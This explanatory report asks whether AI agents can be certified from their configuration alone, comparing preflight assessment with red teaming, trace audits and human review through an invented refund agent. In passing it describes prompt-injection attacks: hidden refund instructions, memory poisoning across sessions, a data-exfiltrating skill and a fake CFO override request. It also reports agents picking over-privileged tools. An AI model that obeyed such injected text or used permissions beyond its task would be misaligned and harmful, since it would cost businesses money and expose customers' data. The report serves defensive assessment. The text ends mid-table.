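# Can an AI agent be certified from its configuration before deployment? Preflight assessment compared with red teaming, trace audits and human review

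## What an agent's configuration contains and what a certificate promises

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot that only explains a shop's refund policy, an agent can pay the refund. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers could cover agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) add that an agent takes its instructions in ordinary language and acts with limited or no human oversight. Companies that deploy agents therefore want some assurance about an agent before it starts work, as do their regulators, customers and insurers.

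Before a run, people set what an agent may do and what instructions it receives. These settings make up the agent's configuration, which a preflight assessment examines before deployment, without running the agent. Whether an independent body could certify an agent from this assessment depends on what the configuration contains and what the certificate promises.

### One run, and the settings behind it

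The refund agent is an invented example of a customer-service agent at an online shop. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The agent's software passes the message to a language model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation, which now shows that the courier delivered the kettle four days ago. The model then requests the returns policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days, and requests a payment of $60. The software checks the amount against a $100 limit and pays. The model writes a reply to the customer, and the run ends. If the kettle had cost $140, the software would have held the payment until an employee approved it. The trace is the ordered record of the run's inputs, tool calls, results and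 outputs.

No single program contains the rules that produced this run. In *Agents as Software*, an essay on applying programming-language research to agents, Barke and Murali (2026) describe an agent's "program" as spread over prompts, tools, memories, policies and the code that connects them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, covers the core components of an agent, which the legal commentary publisher Mondaq summarises as the model, instructions, memory, planning and tools. An assessor needs a list that leaves out planning, which comes from the model and is not set directly, and adds the reach of each tool, which is a separate setting.

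| Part of the configuration | What it controls | Setting in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which language model reads the messages and picks the actions | One dated release from one developer |
| Instructions | The role, rules and stopping points that the model receives as text | Refund damaged goods within 30 days; ask if the order is unclear |
| Tools | The kinds of action open to the agent | Order lookup, policy lookup, payment, email |
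| Permissions | How far each tool reaches: which records, which accounts, what amounts | Reads every order in the shop; pays only to the original card |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between runs, and what can write to it | Notes on each customer's earlier complaints |
| Approval rules | Which actions wait for a person | Payments above $100 |
| Logging | What goes into the trace, and how long it stays there | Every tool call with its arguments and result, for a year |

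A model usually follows its instructions, but software outside the model enforces the limits set by the agent's tools, permissions and approval rules, whatever the model decides. The permissions on an agent's tools together set its authority limit, which is the set of actions it can carry out if the software enforces those permissions as declared. The refund agent needs to read only the complaining customer's order but can read every customer's, so its limit is wider than its work requires. Having a tool or permission that the task does not need is called over-privilege.

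A configuration can also be faulty because its parts don't fit together. Barke and Murali describe a prompt that tells an agent to issue refunds when none of its tools shows whether the returned item has arrived. The prompt and the tools each look harmless alone, so an assessor can find the gap only by reading them together.

Logging is in the table because it limits what anyone can establish later, even though it does not change what the agent does. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so an auditor knows that the agent called the database but not what it requested or received. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that the relevant log entries never contain, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. If the refund agent's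 log left out approvals, nobody could establish from it whether an employee had approved the $140 payment.

### The model is only one part

People often refer to an agent by the name of its model, which leaves out most of what the table lists. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the harness and the agent. The model is the language model, which has no memory across calls and cannot act on its own. The harness is the infrastructure around it, which runs the loop, makes the tool calls and manages the model's input. The agent is the two together. A safety report on the model does not cover the harm an agent could do with the particular tools it is given. With an order-lookup tool, the worst a shop's agent can do is mislead a customer or disclose someone's purchases, but the same model with a payment tool can lose the shop's money.

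Wiedmann and colleagues also measured how much the rest of the configuration matters. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and varied five things: the information it received, its reasoning mode, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, its time budget and the size of its model. They ran every combination five times. Information had the largest effect. Asking the agent in the prompt to check its work hardly changed how it did so, but a dedicated verification tool changed this a good deal. An assessor should therefore be wary of treating an instruction in the prompt as equal to a mechanism in the software.

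Their other main result limits what any configuration evidence can show. In 42% of configurations, some of the five identical runs finished and others did not. The tasks were scientific coding and the measure was completion rather than harm, so the figure does not carry over to a refund agent. But it does mean that an agent can behave differently from one run to the next, even when the description of its configuration is complete and accurate.

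### Preflight assessment and the other kinds of evidence

"Preflight" has no settled meaning for agents. Microsoft's FlightCheck tool runs more than 40 checks on an employee-service agent before deployment, covering licences, identity, integrations and the agent's files. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for enforcing company policy on AI systems, pre-flight evaluation happens during a run. The agent submits a planned action, and a policy engine returns a verdict before the agent commits to the action. *NOMOS* (2026), a method for turning written policies into rules that block tool calls, includes a "behavioral preflight" that applies new rules to recorded runs to see which useful actions they would have stopped.

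This report uses "preflight assessment" in a narrower sense, to mean examining an agent's configuration before deployment without running the agent. Barke and Murali call this static analysis, and they say a warning means that the configuration permits a bad run, not that one has occurred. The definition excludes replaying old runs, because a recorded run is evidence of behaviour. The distinction matters because replay can expose problems that static checks miss. In *NOMOS*, one rule for a telecoms agent had nothing wrong with it as written and passed every static check, but replay showed that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests the agent had made in successful runs.

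*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, groups those methods by what the assessor can see: the declared configuration before a run, the partial trace during the run, or the finished trace afterwards. The same criterion separates preflight assessment from its main alternatives.

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a running agent to find inputs that make it act harmfully. The assessor sees how the agent responds to the attacks the team thought of. A common attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a complaint to the refund agent might contain a hidden line ordering it to refund every purchase on the account.

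A trace audit examines traces to find out whether, where and why an agent went wrong. The assessor sees only what the log captured, which excludes situations that have not yet arisen.

Human review is a person's judgement of an agent's design, a proposed action or a sample of completed work. Under the checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), organisations should settle in advance which decisions need review before the agent acts, which need it afterwards and which need none. The refund agent's $100 rule is one way to settle this. Human review can therefore provide evidence about an agent, and an approval rule that requires it can be part of the configuration being assessed.

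### What makes something a certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not certify anyone, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether the object meets the requirements. If it does, the body issues a statement saying so, and may carry out further checks to keep the statement valid.

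The kinds of agent evidence fit this scheme fairly well. A preflight assessment is an inspection, which in the primer's terms can cover a product's design as well as the product. Red teaming is a form of testing. A trace audit is an audit in the ordinary sense, an objective assessment of records against requirements. All of them produce reports, and Carnahan and Phelps say that a report is evidence that may support a certificate but is not itself an attestation. If a consultant reads the refund agent's configuration and writes twenty pages of findings, the result is a report, and nobody has yet stated that the agent meets a standard.

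A readiness check is different again, because it serves the agent's owner, who wants to know whether to release it. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes one such check, the ProofAgent Index. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour under test (E), the quality of the context it works in (Q), evidence of compliance (C) and governance (G). With equal weights the result is

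PAI = min( (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4), cap ),

where the cap drops below the review threshold if the agent has a disqualifying fault. The geometric mean punishes a single weak score: 90, 90, 90 and 20 give about 62, where an ordinary average would give 72.5. Because E requires running the agent, the index is not a preflight assessment in the sense used here. And a band such as "ready with caveats" helps the owner decide on a release without giving an outsider any independent assurance.

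A certificate is for that outsider, who cannot inspect the agent and has to rely on it. It therefore refers to a published standard, so that the outsider can look up what the agent met. It also identifies what was certified, which for an agent has to be a particular configuration rather than a brand name, and states the scope. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a coffee pot whose standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. A buyer who took that certificate as proof that the whole coffee pot was safe would be mistaken. Similarly, a certificate for the refund agent's payment permissions would not address a buyer's worry about customer data.

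The assessor must also be independent. A supplier may declare that its own product conforms, and Carnahan and Phelps say this generally suits cases where failure would do little harm, where penalties exist for false claims, or where someone can pull bad products from the market. But this declaration is not a certificate, because a company cannot certify itself, as the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) stated in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017). The IAF was the global association of accreditation bodies until it ceased operations in January 2026. Accreditation is recognition by a higher authority that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO lets each certifier of management systems decide whether to seek accreditation, so a genuine certificate can come from a body that nobody has checked. Accreditation for agent certifiers still needs work, and Trout and colleagues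 recommend building accreditation programmes for third-party auditors.

Finally, a certificate needs an end date and a way to withdraw it. An assessor examines an object on particular days, and the certificate becomes less useful as the object changes afterwards. Agents change more easily than household appliances. Barke and Murali point out that an agent may rewrite its own memory, plans or instructions in ways that alter what it does next.

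What a certificate promises also depends on whether it covers a product or an organisation. Management-system certification, such as ISO 9001 for quality, covers how an organisation runs its affairs. *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, a guide by the certifier DNV, describes an initial audit of the management system followed by regular audits to keep the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to organisations that manage AI. The online shop could hold such a certificate, with documented policies and trained staff, and still release a refund agent with no payment limit. The certificate would remain accurate because it covers the shop's management system, not the agent.

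### Does the car have brakes, or does it stop?

A certificate can establish no more than its standard requires. Some standards require a safeguard to be present, while others set a result and a method of measuring it. The US rules for car brakes, in eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, do both. One clause requires a brake system that acts on all wheels, which an inspector can confirm by looking. Another requires the car to stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h, and somebody has to drive the car to confirm that. The standard specifies six stops on a surface of stated friction, with a limit on the force applied to the pedal.

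Carnahan and Phelps advise writing standards around performance where possible, because a rule that fixes the design shuts out better designs. For example, the brake standard requires a foot control, which makes little sense in a car that no human will ever drive. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for such cars, but its stopping distances would still apply to them.

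For agents, the nearest thing to a stopping distance is a reliability target. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a procedure for testing whether an agent meets one. Evaluators choose a policy for when humans step in, freeze it, and then run the agent and humans together on held-out cases. The agent qualifies only if the results statistically support the target. To support a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence, an assessor would need 299 independent cases without a failure. The brake test is less strict, since a car passes if just one of its six stops falls within the distance. That is reasonable for measuring what the brakes can do, but a shop couldn't use the best of six runs to estimate how often its agent pays the wrong person.

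The presence of a rule is much easier to check. A preflight assessor can read the configuration and see whether it contains an approval rule for payments above $100. The claim that the refund agent pays only customers who are entitled to a refund is about behaviour, and it seems that only running the agent could support it. The claim that the agent cannot pay out more than $100 without an employee's approval is harder to classify. It is stronger than the claim that a rule exists, but it is about what the agent can do rather than what it will choose to do, so it may follow from the permissions alone. Which of these claims, and others like them, could a certificate based on configuration alone support?

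## How a preflight assessment is carried out

The claims a configuration can support depend on what an assessor can learn by reading it. Published tools each cover part of the assessment. Some scan files for known faults, some list what the agent can do, and some use a language model to judge whether the agent needs a given permission. Together they suggest a six-step procedure.

| Step | What the assessor needs | What the step produces |
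|---|---|---|
| Collect the files | Access to the code repository and the live system's settings | A dated copy of everything that configures the agent |
| Build an inventory | The collected files | One list of tools, data, credentials, memory and approvals |
| Compare permissions with the task | The inventory and a description of the agent's job | Permissions that the job does not need |
| Check combinations | The inventory | Permissions that are dangerous together |
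| Check version pinning, logging and approval points | The inventory and the documentation of the software that runs the agent | Parts that can change unnoticed, gaps in the log, actions that nobody approves |
| Rate and report | All the findings | A ranked list with the evidence for each finding |

The refund agent's configuration, gathered in one place, might look like this:

```
model:          one dated release
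instructions:   refund damaged goods within 30 days; ask if unclear
tools:
  order_lookup:   read customer database, all customers
                  (package: orders-server, no version given)
  policy_lookup:  read returns policy
  payment:        refund to original card only
  email:          send to any address
memory:         notes on each customer's earlier complaints
approval:       payments above $100
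logging:        tool calls, arguments, results; keep one year
```

### Collecting the files

A real configuration is rarely in one file. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents whose settings people had published in code repositories. The median setup had six components, such as instruction files, tool declarations and scripts that run at fixed moments, and the largest had 500. An assessor has to find all of these, along with any settings kept outside the repository. For example, the refund agent's $100 limit might be set in a file, in the payment provider's control panel, or in both, and if it is set in both, the two values may differ.

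Software can do much of the collecting. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a design for managing agents at financial institutions in which a program scans an agent's files and records its model and version, its tools, a hash of its instructions and any other agents it depends on. (A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes.) The scan runs again after every change to the files and on a schedule.

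The assessor also needs to know which software reads the files, and which version, because the same line can have different effects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that bypasses permission prompts. According to the documentation Kapner and colleagues consulted, this setting stopped taking effect in a project's own files at version 2.1.257. Without the version number, an assessor who found the setting in a project file could not tell whether it bypassed the prompts or did nothing.

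### Building the inventory

The next step turns the files into a list of what the agent can reach and do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard format for this list, modeled on the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a software product. A software bill of materials can show that an agent includes a web-browsing library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. AgentRiskBOM has fields for the agent's owner and purpose, its model, instructions, tools, data sources, memory, credentials, approval rules, logs and links to other agents. The refund agent's entry for its payment tool would record where the tool came from, what it can change, which credential it uses and when it needs approval.

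An owner who wants to keep the instructions confidential can enter a hash of them instead, which lets a reader detect later changes without seeing the text. An assessor who lacks the information for a field can mark it "unknown", which is more useful than omitting the field.

Because the inventory is structured data, an owner can sign it and software can compare two versions. Dutta and Moharir tested the comparison on inventories of 13 open-source agents. They introduced 33 changes, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval rule or switching off logging, and their software detected and correctly classified all 33. But they made these changes in the inventories themselves. The result shows that software can reliably compare two inventories, but the test did not cover whether anyone would notice a change to an agent that its owner had not entered.

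They also report that the format exposes 100% of their risk categories, compared with 10.5% for a software bill of materials. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because they defined each category by the fields a reviewer would need to notice it and designed their format to contain such fields.

An inventory fails when its entries are wrong. A signature can show who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entries are correct. Dutta and Moharir accept that the format depends on accurate declarations and say that it is not a safety certificate. Even an accurate list of declared permissions doesn't show whether the live system enforces them.

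### Comparing each permission with the task

After taking the inventory, the assessor looks for over-privilege. The refund agent has access to every customer's orders and can write to any address, although it needs to reply only to the customer who complained. Its payment tool is more tightly restricted, since it can send money only to the card that paid for the order.

An unnecessary permission can do harm even if the agent has no reason to use it, because agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires, especially after another tool has failed. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 544 scenarios to test whether stating each tool's level of privilege in its description would reduce these choices. In the best case, it reduced them by 19.3 percentage points,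 or half. They regard labels as an easy addition to enforced limits and not a replacement, so an assessor should still recommend removing permissions the agent does not need.

**Fixed rules.** Some faults are bad in almost any agent, and software can look for them without knowing the task. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner with 57 such rules. Part of the scanner checks program code for faults such as a tool that executes a model's text as code, which may let an attacker who controls the text control the computer. The scanner traces text from where it enters a function to any dangerous operation, and gives each finding a confidence score. A finding starts at 0.90 inside a tool and 0.55 in ordinary code. If the code cleans the text first, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20, so 0.90 becomes 0.18. It hides findings below 0.30 as probable false alarms.

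Another part reads configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. Its rules flag problems such as overly broad file system access, tool servers from unverified sources, missing authentication and exposed credentials.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms. Its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 87%, its recall (the share of real flaws it found) was 95%, and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) was 0.909. Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, raised no false alarms but found only 10 flaws. These are good results, though the test was small and the same team built both the scanner and the test. All six false alarms came from the MCP rules, the part of the scanner closest to a check on permissions. The scanner also loses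 track of text that passes from one function to another, and for languages other than Python it does little more than match patterns.

The more basic limit is that a fixed rule does not take the agent's job into account. For example, a backup agent probably needs access to the whole file system, but the same access would probably be a fault in a refund agent.

**A language model as judge.** A language model can read a description of the job and assess whether each permission fits it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The paper reports one skill that was supposed to chart a user's working hours but also contained instructions to collect the user's command history and send it to an outside recipient on Telegram. A general rule against sending messages would not solve this problem, because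 another skill may need to send them to do its job.

SkillScope first breaks a skill down into individual actions. A model then receives the skill's stated purpose, one action, and the steps before and after it, and decides whether to clear the action or keep it as suspected over-privilege. On 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model kept 281 of 289 over-privileged actions and 129 harmless ones, for a recall of 97% and a precision of 69%. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, kept 247 of the over-privileged actions and 203 harmless ones, so a preflight report that relies on a model's judgement should name the model.

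Whether a suspect action is excessive often depends on the user's request. Sending a report to a colleague, for example, is necessary if the user asked the agent to share it but excessive if the user asked only for a summary. SkillScope settles these cases by running the skill with and without the action, which takes it beyond preflight assessment. When Wu and colleagues replaced the runs with a judge that only read the files, F1 for identifying over-privileged skills fell from 94.5% to 79.2%.

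In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a rule-based scanner on 1,182 declared configurations. The model had an F1 of 0.695 and the scanner 0.648, though models had also produced many of the labels. Flagging every permission as excessive scored about 0.60. Neither method is therefore accurate enough to remove permissions without a person checking the list.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out another difficulty, which no judge can remove: a single set of permissions wide enough for everything an agent does will often be too wide for any one task. Over a year, the refund agent may well need to read thousands of customers' orders, but it needs only one customer's in a single run. An assessor who compares the permission with the agent's overall job might pass it. The better finding is that the shop should limit each lookup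 to the customer whose complaint the agent is handling.

### Checking dangerous combinations

Permissions that pass one at a time can still be dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
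- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta acknowledges two earlier ideas behind the rule. One is a rule of the same name from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, under which programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. The other is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison was concerned with data theft, whereas Meta's third property also covers changes the agent makes. The refund agent is an example of why that matters.

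The agent reads emails from anyone, so it processes untrustworthy inputs. It reads the customer database, which is private data. It also sends email and pays refunds. It therefore has all three properties, and the obvious remedy is to remove its email tool.

| Design of the refund agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or messages without approval | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
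| As configured | Yes | Yes | Refunds up to $100; all emails | No |
| No email tool | Yes | Yes | Refunds up to $100 | No |
| No email tool, approval for every refund | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Email tool, approval for every refund | Yes | Yes | All emails | No |
| Email tool, approval for every refund and email | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |

Removing email does not fix the breach, because a refund also changes state. Suppose a customer has bought ten items at $60 each and hides an instruction to refund them all in a complaint. Each refund is below the $100 limit, so the agent could pay out $600 without anyone seeing it. If an employee has to approve every refund, the instruction can still mislead the agent, but the agent cannot pay out money on its own. A shop that keeps the email tool must also prevent the agent from sending one customer's records to another, which it could do by having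 an employee approve each draft.

Meta's rule applies within a session, and an agent can satisfy it by starting a new session with none of the earlier text. But the refund agent keeps notes on earlier complaints, so an attacker's instruction could enter those notes in one session and reach the model in the next. The assessor should therefore treat the notes as untrusted input too.

The same problem can arise between agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of several agents in a company may combine. If the shop split its refund agent into one agent that read complaints and another that looked up customers and paid refunds, each alone might lack at least one of the three properties. Together they would have all three if the first passed a customer's words to the second. An assessor who examined each agent separately would miss this.

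Order matters as well. Barke and Murali describe three checks on a refund workflow:

1. The payment request has to make sense in itself, with an amount above zero and no more than the order's total.
2. The details in the request have to come from somewhere real, such as an order number that an earlier lookup returned.
3. The agent must not be able to reach the payment before the workflow has established what justifies it, for example that the shop has received the returned item.

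An assessor can apply the last check by tracing every route through the workflow and looking for one that reaches the payment before the lookup. The refund agent's configuration contains such a route, because only the model's instructions specify that order and nothing enforces it.

Checks on combinations tend to produce false alarms, because possible connections are easy to find but few are harmful. Kapner and colleagues tried an experimental rule to detect secret credentials being sent out to the network. It flagged six repositories, all of them false alarms. In five, a key was going to the service that had issued it, and in the sixth, the rule had misclassified a token counter as credential access.

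An agent that passes the rule of two can still go wrong in many ways. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may confirm a warning without reading it.

### Checking version pinning, logging and approval points

The assessor next checks whether the agent will continue to match its description, whether anyone could later reconstruct what it did, and where a person can stop it.

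Pinning a component means naming the exact version the agent should use. The refund agent pins its model but not the package it uses to look up orders. When the shop's software next downloads that package, it may get different code, even though nobody has changed the configuration.

This fault is common. In September 2026 Kapner and colleagues scanned 2,660 setups for coding agents and found that 409 (15.4%) had an unpinned MCP package or gave the agent broad advance permission to run commands. Of these, 260 had unpinned packages, which was about a quarter of all the setups that used MCP. Another check found that 67 setups gave broad permission in their settings, for example by letting the agent run any Python program without asking, and 101 gave it through a skill. (Some had more than one fault.) The repositories were public and mostly advertised their agent tooling, so the rate may well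 differ in companies' private systems. The researchers counted what the files declared and did not measure what happened when the agents ran.

The researchers also had to correct their counts because they had misread what one permission allowed. The standard command "find" searches for files, but it can also delete them or run another program on them. The scanner therefore treated blanket permission to use "find" as permission to execute anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, blanket permission does not cover the forms of the command that execute or delete, so the agent still needs approval for those.

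Correcting the reading removed 62 findings. The study counted six kinds of fault, including missing descriptions and formatting errors. Before any review of individual cases, the number of setups with at least one of these faults fell from 503 to 488. The number did not fall further because many of the affected setups also had other faults.

The researchers had written a second program to check the scanner's results, but it confirmed these findings because it used the same mistaken interpretation. Agreement between two tools is weak evidence if both interpret permissions the same way. Kapner and colleagues recommend testing documented exceptions for each version of the software.

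To assess logging, the assessor compares what the log records with what an investigator would need. Narayanan and Nagaraj want each record to include the agent's identity, the time, a hash of the input, the model's written reasoning, the tools it used, what they returned, the action and the output. They also want it to be impossible to edit the log without detection. The refund agent's log falls short because it leaves out approvals. Such gaps seem to be common. When Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 open-source agents on how well someone could reconstruct an incident, the coding agents did best, averaging 35 out of 100.

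Approval points are harder to judge from a file. The assessor can list which actions wait for a person and which do not, and can check that the person will see enough to decide. The file does not show how carefully that person will look. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That could mean that the requests were fine or that people had stopped reading them. This is a problem for the refund agent, because fixing its rule-of-two breach means asking for approval much more often. An assessor who recommends that fix should also ask how many requests each employee will face in a day.

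### Rating and reporting the findings

By now the assessor may have dozens of findings, and the owner wants to know which to fix first. Companies with many agents also want to know which agents need the most attention. Trout and colleagues recommend a standard rating schedule for agent systems, like the one US insurers use for fire protection. In the meantime, assessment designers devise their own scoring systems.

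Narayanan and Nagaraj's is a clear example. Their risk score is

R = αIA + (1 − α)T.

I is impact, the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do, on a scale from 1 to 10. A is the agent's degree of autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T measures the tools. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, up to a total of 20. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much impact and autonomy count relative to tools, and the assessment uses 0.6. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into Tier 1, which gets the strictest testing. Those that score below 15.2 go into Tier 3, and the rest go into Tier 2.

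The refund agent has two lookup tools that read internal data and two tools, payment and email, whose effects it cannot undo. That makes T = 0.5 + 0.5 + 5 + 5 = 11. Its autonomy is 4, the level at which only exceptions go to a person. If the assessor rates its impact at 5, the score is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 11 = 16.4, which is Tier 2. With an impact rating of 4, the score is 14.0, which is Tier 3. Reasonable people could easily differ by one point here, and that would change how much testing the agent gets.

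The cap on T is meant to stop a long list of harmless tools from making an agent look dangerous. It works in the authors' example of an indexing agent with 60 read-only tools, which scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. The number of tools alone cannot lift an agent with little impact or autonomy out of Tier 3, but it can lift one that is near the boundary, although the authors conclude that it never can. For example, if the shop gave the refund agent seven more read-only lookups, with its impact at 4, its score would rise from 14.0 to 15.4, which would put it in Tier 2.

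The ranking of agents also depends on α. Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated inventory includes AG-05, which monitors position limits (I = 7, A = 4, T = 8), and AG-06, which standardises market data (I = 6, A = 4, T = 9). AG-05 has more potential impact and AG-06 has the weightier tools. Subtracting one score from the other gives

(28α + 8(1 − α)) − (24α + 9(1 − α)) = 5α − 1,

which is zero when α is 0.2. Above that value AG-05 is the riskier agent, and below it AG-06 is.

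| α | Score of AG-05 | Score of AG-06 | Riskier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20.0 | 18.0 | AG-05 |
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.5 | AG-06 |

Neither agent changes between the rows. The paper's α of 0.6 is far from 0.2, so only someone with quite different views about tools would reverse this pair. Other pairs reverse more easily. The inventory's credit decision agent outranks its portfolio risk agent at 0.6, but the order reverses once α falls below a third.

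AgentRiskBOM has the same weakness. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two formulas that used different weights. The two rankings were broadly similar (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order), but the formulas gave the same risk label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", to only 46% of the agents. Dutta and Moharir conclude that the scores are useful for deciding what to look at first but should not serve as automated certification.

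A score is therefore of little use to an outsider without its inputs and weights. The individual findings matter more, and Kapner and colleagues suggest that each should contain three things: the line in the configuration, how the software interprets it, and evidence for any harm the assessor claims could result. For the refund agent, one finding would be that the email tool accepts any address, although the job requires only the complaining customer's. The assessor would cite the file and the software version, explain that a hidden instruction could send other customers' records to an attacker, and recommend fixing the recipient. The report should also list any settings the assessor could not obtain, so that readers don't assume they were checked.

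## What a configuration can and cannot prove

An assessor might make four kinds of claim about an agent: that a safeguard is present, that a capability is absent, that harm is capped, or that harm is unlikely. A configuration can support the first three if certain conditions hold, but it cannot show by itself that harm is unlikely.

| Kind of claim | Example for the refund agent | What the assessor has to establish |
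|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is present | Payments above $100 wait for an employee | The live settings contain the rule |
| A capability is absent | The agent cannot send money to a new card | No tool, credential or other agent within its reach can do so |
| Harm is capped | The agent cannot refund more than a set sum in a day | Something outside the model enforces the sum on every refund |
| Harm is unlikely | The agent seldom refunds customers who are not entitled | How often it does so when it runs |

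The earlier claim that the refund agent cannot pay out more than $100 without approval belongs in the third row, as a cap on a single payment.

### Safeguards that are present but may not work

An assessor can find a log or an approval rule by reading the settings, but whether it works is a separate matter. Nian and colleagues examine this for accountability, meaning the ability to establish afterwards what an agent did, whether it complied and who was responsible. They list five properties that accountability needs. In their judgement, inspecting code and settings before deployment gives a partial signal about all five and guarantees none. Applied to an agent like the shop's, their list looks like this:

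| Property | A gap the assessor can flag | What stays unknown before a run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The log has no field for a tool's arguments | Whether the software fills in the field every time |
| Lifecycle coverage | The log has no entries for retries or blocked attempts | Which of these steps a run went through |
| Policy checkability | The log has no field for approvals | Whether a particular refund complied |
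| Responsibility attribution | Nothing identifies the employee who approves | Who caused a particular refund |
| Evidence integrity | Staff can edit the log | Whether anyone has altered it |

Inspection is better at ruling out accountability than at confirming it. Because the refund agent's log has no approvals field, nobody can use the log to check whether the approval rule was followed. Adding the field would not guarantee that the software fills it in.

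Nian and colleagues also report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, using the rule-based scanner that Zhang and colleagues built. The scanner produced 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues treat the findings as indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit, and call the result a lower bound. Calling it a lower bound seems a little generous, since a scanner can raise false alarms and only 134 findings were in its highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that their team overlaps with the scanner's makers.

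### The argument from permissions

Claims that an agent lacks a capability or cannot exceed a cap rest on the following argument. Let P be the set of actions that the agent's permissions allow. Suppose that software outside the model checks every action before it happens and lets through only actions in P. Then everything the agent does is in P. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model is confused or under an attacker's control. If the check works as declared, P is the agent's authority limit.

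*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes an action from a finite list, a separate program allows or denies it, and a trusted component carries out allowed actions. The paper states as a theorem that if the program is deterministic, contains no language model and sees every action, no output from the model can cause a denied action to be carried out. Bhattarai and Vu describe this as a guarantee about authorization, not behaviour. An agent with permission to send email, for example, can still send a harmful one.

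*Trident* (2026), a security design for agents whose permissions vary by task, similarly proves that the actions open to the agent at every step stay within a fixed outer policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that every action passes through the monitor, that the tools' descriptions are accurate, that the outer policy never changes, and that the channel for human approvals is trustworthy. An assessor relying on such a theorem has to check its assumptions in the actual deployment.

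*SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents' permissions fail, proves that no method can determine for every agent, from its instructions, whether it will keep to its permissions without an enforced check. The proof uses an agent that simulates a computer program and takes a forbidden action only if the program eventually stops. A method that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible. The theorem covers arbitrary agents with unlimited running time, so it doesn't rule out a verdict on one simple agent. In practice, an enforced check also avoids the need to predict an agent's exact sequence of tool calls. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that nobody can determine this sequence beforehand, because the agent reacts to what it reads.

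Because of the same feature, the argument cannot establish which of the permitted actions the agent will choose, or how often it will choose them.

### A limit in the prompt is a request

The argument fails if the supposed check is only a sentence in the instructions. Uppala (2026) tested this in *Prompts Don't Protect* with 200 adversarial tasks that pushed an agent towards tools outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000.

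| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | Prompt lists the allowed tools and forbids the rest | Proxy removes the forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
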